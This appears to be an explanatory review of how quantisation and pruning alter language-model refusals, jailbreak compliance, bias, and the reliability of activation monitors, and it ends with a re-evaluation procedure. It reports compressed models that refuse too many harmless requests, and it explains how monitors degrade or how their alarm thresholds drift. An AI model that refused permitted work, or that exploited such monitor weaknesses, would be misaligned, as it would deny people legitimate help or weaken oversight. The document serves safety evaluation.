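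There were two settings. In a stress test, the reply had already begun to comply with a harmful request, and the test measured whether the model carried on. In a more realistic setting, the model answered 400 jailbreak prompts, which are prompts written to get around safety training. A judge model decided whether each reply complied. The changes from the 16-bit original were:

| Model | Stress test, 8-bit: labels changed | Stress test, 8-bit: net change in compliance | Stress test, 4-bit: labels changed | Stress test, 4-bit: net change in compliance | Jailbreak prompts, 4-bit: net change in compliance |
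|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 points | 18.0% | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only two of the net changes were significant, and they went in opposite directions. The 4-bit Qwen2.5 continued harmful replies more often, while the 4-bit Llama complied with fewer jailbreak prompts (34.8%, down from 45.0%). 8-bit compression changed up to a tenth of the labels with no significant net effect, so a changed label on one prompt is not evidence of harm.

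The 4-bit Llama also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not simply become safer. It refused plain harmless requests about as often as before.

To find out where the two changes came from, Kaya took the rounding error of every weight and altered it. In the four-weight example at the start, rounding moved a weight from 0.30 to 0.40, an error of +0.10. Reversing this error gives a weight of 0.20, and halving it gives 0.35. Kaya also shuffled the errors among neighbouring weights, and replaced them with random noise of the same overall size. Here are the net changes in compliance, for each model in the setting where it had shifted:

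| Version of the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, stress test | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 4-bit copy | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Rounding errors reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors and random noise, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| MXFP4, another 4-bit format | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M, llama.cpp's 4-bit format | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Reversing the errors reversed the sign of the estimate, and the effect grew roughly in proportion to the size of the errors. The direction of each shift therefore depends on the specific rounding error, because a general sensitivity to disturbance would have shifted the random versions the same way.

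This doesn't mean that quantisation disturbs refusals more than noise of the same size does. The random versions average near zero, but individual ones moved Llama by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. The real error had a larger effect than any of the six random versions, which would happen one time in seven if it were just another random draw. Kaya's confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for this spread between draws. The effects of shuffled errors were similarly unpredictable in Masud and Shefa's experiment with the panda preference.

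The experiment also shows that a quality check can be a poor guide to how compression changes a model's behaviour. Kaya measured the likelihood that each copy gave to the original model's harmless replies. With half the rounding error, Llama's average loss on this text rose by only 0.005 nats per token, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. MXFP4 reduced likelihood more than any other 4-bit format in the main comparison, yet it left Qwen2.5's behaviour in the stress test almost unchanged.

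### Real refusals and broken replies

A model can also produce fewer harmful replies because it has stopped making sense. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, separated the two cases for LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that reads images as well as text. They built a set of 420 harmful inputs, each paired with a harmless counterpart. Some inputs were harmful because of the text, others because of the image or words inside it. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply refused and whether it was coherent:

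| Version | Coherent refusal | Incoherent reply | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| Wanda, 10% pruned | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| Wanda, 30% pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| Wanda, 50% pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| NF4, 4-bit | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

The half-pruned model gave almost 50% fewer coherent refusals than the original. Among coherent replies, it refused 28% of the time, compared with 39% for the original. A test that counted only harmful replies would still rank it as the safest of the five.

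The drop with 4-bit storage is less certain. If each figure covers all 420 inputs, the drop of 5.1 points amounts to about 21 replies, and its unpaired 95% interval of ±6.5 points includes zero. A paired comparison might show whether the drop is real.

Sparing a few important components of the network may not protect refusals. Elluru and colleagues identified the 30 components that seemed to matter most for refusing and pruned only those by half. The model then refused 32.5% of harmful inputs, almost the same as when they pruned 30 random components (32.6%).

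### Bias that moves in both directions

Like accuracy, an overall bias score can stay the same while individual responses change. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten chat models with 50 quantised copies on 13 bias datasets. On some datasets, many responses flipped between biased and unbiased even where quantisation did not significantly change the overall score. The share of responses that flipped was 13% to 14% on two multiple-choice tests and 21% on a test of five-turn conversations, where Llama Guard classified the final reply.

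Responses the model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, and 4-bit quantisation changed 4 to 6 times as many responses as 8-bit quantisation. Hua and colleagues also trained models to be less certain before quantising them, and more responses changed. This is evidence that uncertainty causes the changes and isn't just correlated with them. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

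The 21% includes any changes due to noise, so part of it may be the harmless churn that Kaya saw at 8 bits. The results for individual groups of people are more worrying. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others, and these changes can cancel out in the average. After correction for the number of tests, 11.4% of the overall scores had changed significantly, with increases and decreases about equally common.

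Pruning can have a much larger effect. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, used 12,148 questions that don't contain enough information to answer, so the right choice is always "unknown". One of the two wrong options matches a stereotype. They put each question to each model five times. With Wanda, the results were:

| Model | Perplexity, half pruned | Stereotyped answers: original | Half pruned | 70% pruned | Unbiased questions that became biased: half pruned | 70% pruned |
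|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +46.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 1.3% | 58.8% |
| Mistral-7B | +3.5% | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 41.1% | 55.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +27.6% | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 7.9% | 47.8% |

Mistral pruned by half is the clearest case of damage that doesn't show up in perplexity. Its perplexity barely rose, but it picked the stereotype in more than half of its answers, well above the 33% expected from guessing. The other two models had worse perplexity but almost no change in bias.

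Guessing could explain much of the result at 70%. Gemma's rate of 33.2% is what random choice among three options would give. Rath and Maliakkal count a question as newly biased if the model never picked the stereotype before pruning but picks it at least once in five attempts afterwards. A model that made the same random guess every time would pick the stereotype on 33% of questions, and one that guessed afresh each time would pick it at least once on 1 − (2/3)⁵ = 87%. The observed 48% to 59% lies between the two. Rath and Maliakkal compare these figures with the 21% for quantisation and conclude that pruning is far riskier. The two are not directly comparable, because their figures cover only questions that were unbiased to begin with, at a very heavy level of pruning.

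### Compression that preserves or improves safety

Milder quantisation often has little effect on refusals. In Kaya's study, 8-bit quantisation did not significantly change any compliance rate after correction for multiple tests. In Kadadekar's study, quantising to between 4 and 8 bits with llama.cpp changed the judged refusal rate by less than 3 points, although one of the six Q4_K_M copies failed the wider safety checks. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) also found that 8-bit weights and activations maintained safety when prompts were randomly altered, while 4-bit weights tended to reduce it. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness.

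Some researchers prune models in order to make them safer. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, remove about 3% of a model's weights, choosing those that contribute more to unsafe replies than to safe ones. The effects were:

| Model | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
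| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7% → 3.8% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| LLaVA (images and text) | 17.1% → 2.0% | 17.0% → 26.3% | 7.88 → 6.45 |

The method works on a model that is already quantised, and it adds no delay when the model runs. But in Mistral-7B it raised wrongly refused requests by 23 points while cutting unsafe replies by 22, so the model became more cautious about everything. Removing 3% of the weights also saves no meaningful memory. Pruning can increase or reduce refusals, depending on which weights are removed, but these results are not evidence that pruning for size would make a model safer.

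### Why the studies disagree

Two of these studies tested the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 after 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ and got very different results. In Kadadekar's tests, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 22.7 percentage points after AWQ and 20.9 after GPTQ. In Kaya's, AWQ had no clear effect, and GPTQ lowered compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.2 points. Kadadekar used plain harmful requests, while Kaya used disguised ones. Kaya also compressed the model with different software, so the rounding errors probably differed even though the methods had the same names.

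The number of bits per weight is a poor guide to behaviour. Kaya's Q4_K_M copy of Qwen2.5 and a copy made with finer rounding groups both used 5.00 bits per weight, but only the second raised compliance in the stress test, by 4.1 points.

Models also differ in how firmly they hold a behaviour. *QuantiBias* (2026) found that refusals stayed intact as precision fell while bias in open-ended answers got worse, and explains this by margins. If a behaviour has a margin m over the alternative, and rounding disturbs that margin by a random amount with standard deviation σ, the probability that the behaviour changes is about

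Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of 4σ gives a probability of 0.003%. Removing one bit doubles the rounding step and so doubles σ, which raises the probability to 2.3%, and removing another raises it to 16%. A behaviour with a wide margin can thus survive several cuts in precision and then deteriorate quickly. The large losses in Kadadekar's smallest models would fit this account if their refusals had narrow margins to start with. The formula gives only the chance of a change, though, and can't predict whether a model will refuse more or less overall.

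Safety results also depend on how replies are scored. Kaya checked 400 pairs of replies by hand and found harmful content more often than the judge model did. For Qwen2.5 in the stress test, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies harmful, but the estimate from the human labels was 38.3%. Using the human labels also raised the estimated effect of 4-bit quantisation from 6.2 points to 19.4, with a wide interval of 6.0 to 33.4. Most of the disputed replies had been cut off at the 128-token limit, so the labeller had to decide whether an unfinished reply had begun to help. Kaya was the only human labeller, and the judge was itself a 4-bit model.

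### Do activation monitors still work?

Some systems also include an activation monitor, or probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate, for example, whether a prompt is harmful. Developers usually train the probe on the original model, so compression could make it less accurate.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained monitors on two chat models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and prompts that a model should refuse. Duan then kept the monitors fixed while the models changed, and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

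| Change to the model | Tests | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit, bitsandbytes | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning often made the monitors much worse, while quantisation did little harm and merging the adapter made almost no difference. The 840 quantisation tests are not fully independent, since they repeat the same few monitors at six depths with five training samples each. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports the same pattern in two Qwen models. Quantisation lowered the AUC of ordinary monitors by 0.2 to 3.6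 points on a scale of 100, and fine-tuning on refusals lowered it by 5 to 10.

Each study offers a remedy. Bakker and Louizos use activations from several layers to measure each input's distance from a fixed set of example prompts, and train the monitor on those distances. Quantisation then reduced the monitor's performance by at most 0.3 points. Duan runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 monitors that needed it. A monitor counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or its AUC rose above 0.70.

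Compression can make a monitor's alarm threshold wrong without changing its AUC, because AUC depends only on how the monitor ranks the inputs. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of harmless prompts, and quantisation raises every score by the same small amount. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but at the old threshold the monitor might now flag 3%. With 100,000 harmless prompts a day, that would mean 3,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

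Compression more easily disrupts finer readings of a model's internals. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of features meant to represent recognisable concepts. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activity in the original and quantised models correlated above 0.9. In Gemma-2-2B, 99.1% of features survived at 8 bits, 81.3% at 7, 51.3% at 6 and 12.4% at 4. Perplexity improved by 5.6% at 7 bits, despite the loss of features.

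The two sets of results are compatible. A monitor only has to separate two classes and can use the whole activation, so it can tolerate distortion that would make a single feature unreliable. The feature study also used plain rounding with one scale for each output, which is harsher than common 4-bit methods and raised perplexity by 46% at 4 bits.

A working monitor does not show that the model still behaves well. Kadadekar compared the internal direction associated with refusal before and after quantisation. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.97 in every quantised copy tested, including copies that had lost most of their refusals.

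### A procedure for re-evaluation

1. **Test the version that users get.** The record should include the weight file, the engine, the system prompt, the precision of the KV cache and whether the adapter is merged. Small details matter. In *Chinese Decision* (2026), merging a LoRA adapter into 16-bit weights changed 0.5% to 0.7% of decisions, and 8-bit quantisation changed about 1%. If another company serves the model, fingerprints of its activations can reveal a substitution. The method in *DiFR* (2025) detected 4-bit quantisation of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model within about four tokens.

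2. **Include harmless requests.** Otherwise a model that refuses too much will look safe. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) combines harmful requests with 450 prompts that test for excessive refusal and 541 that test how well the model follows instructions. The prompts should also cover the languages that users speak, as in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), which tests English, Korean and Arabic. Bias tests need enough questions about each group to report it separately.

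3. **Run the reference model and the copy on the same prompts, with a control.** The control can be a rerun of the reference model, which gives the noise floor, or an 8-bit copy, as in Kaya's study. For a fine-tuned model, the base model belongs in the comparison too, as when measuring retained gain.

4. **Sort replies into refusals, compliance and incoherent text.** The same judge should label both models' replies without knowing which model wrote them, and people should check the pairs on which the labels differ, plus a random sample of the rest. It is better not to quantise the judge just for this purpose. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), 4-bit quantisation reversed 3.99% of the choices of one model that scores replies, while its accuracy moved by only 0.03 points. If the judge has a certificate, the certificate applies only to the version that its developers certified.

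5. **Compare the answers pair by pair.** The report should list the prompts that changed in each direction, then test the net change against a tolerance chosen in advance. If 18% of labels change, as in Kaya's 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5 and Llama, about 620 prompts give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points when the true difference is zero. A tolerance of 2 points takes about 3,850.

6. **Set the thresholds again.** In *Chinese Decision*, 8-bit quantisation changed overall accuracy by at most 0.018 points but moved the probability of a single decision by up to 0.28. That is enough to carry a borderline case across a blocking threshold. To restore a false-alarm rate of 1%, the engineer can run 10,000 harmless prompts through the compressed copy and place the threshold so that 100 of them score above it. Labelled harmful prompts then show how many real cases the system misses at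 that setting.

7. **Repeat the tests after every change of precision.** This includes changes to the KV cache and a switch between two formats with the same number of bits. For the monitors, Duan recommends spot checks after quantisation and full revalidation after fine-tuning. Refusals and bias need the full comparison each time, because nothing that Kaya measured could predict which copies would shift.
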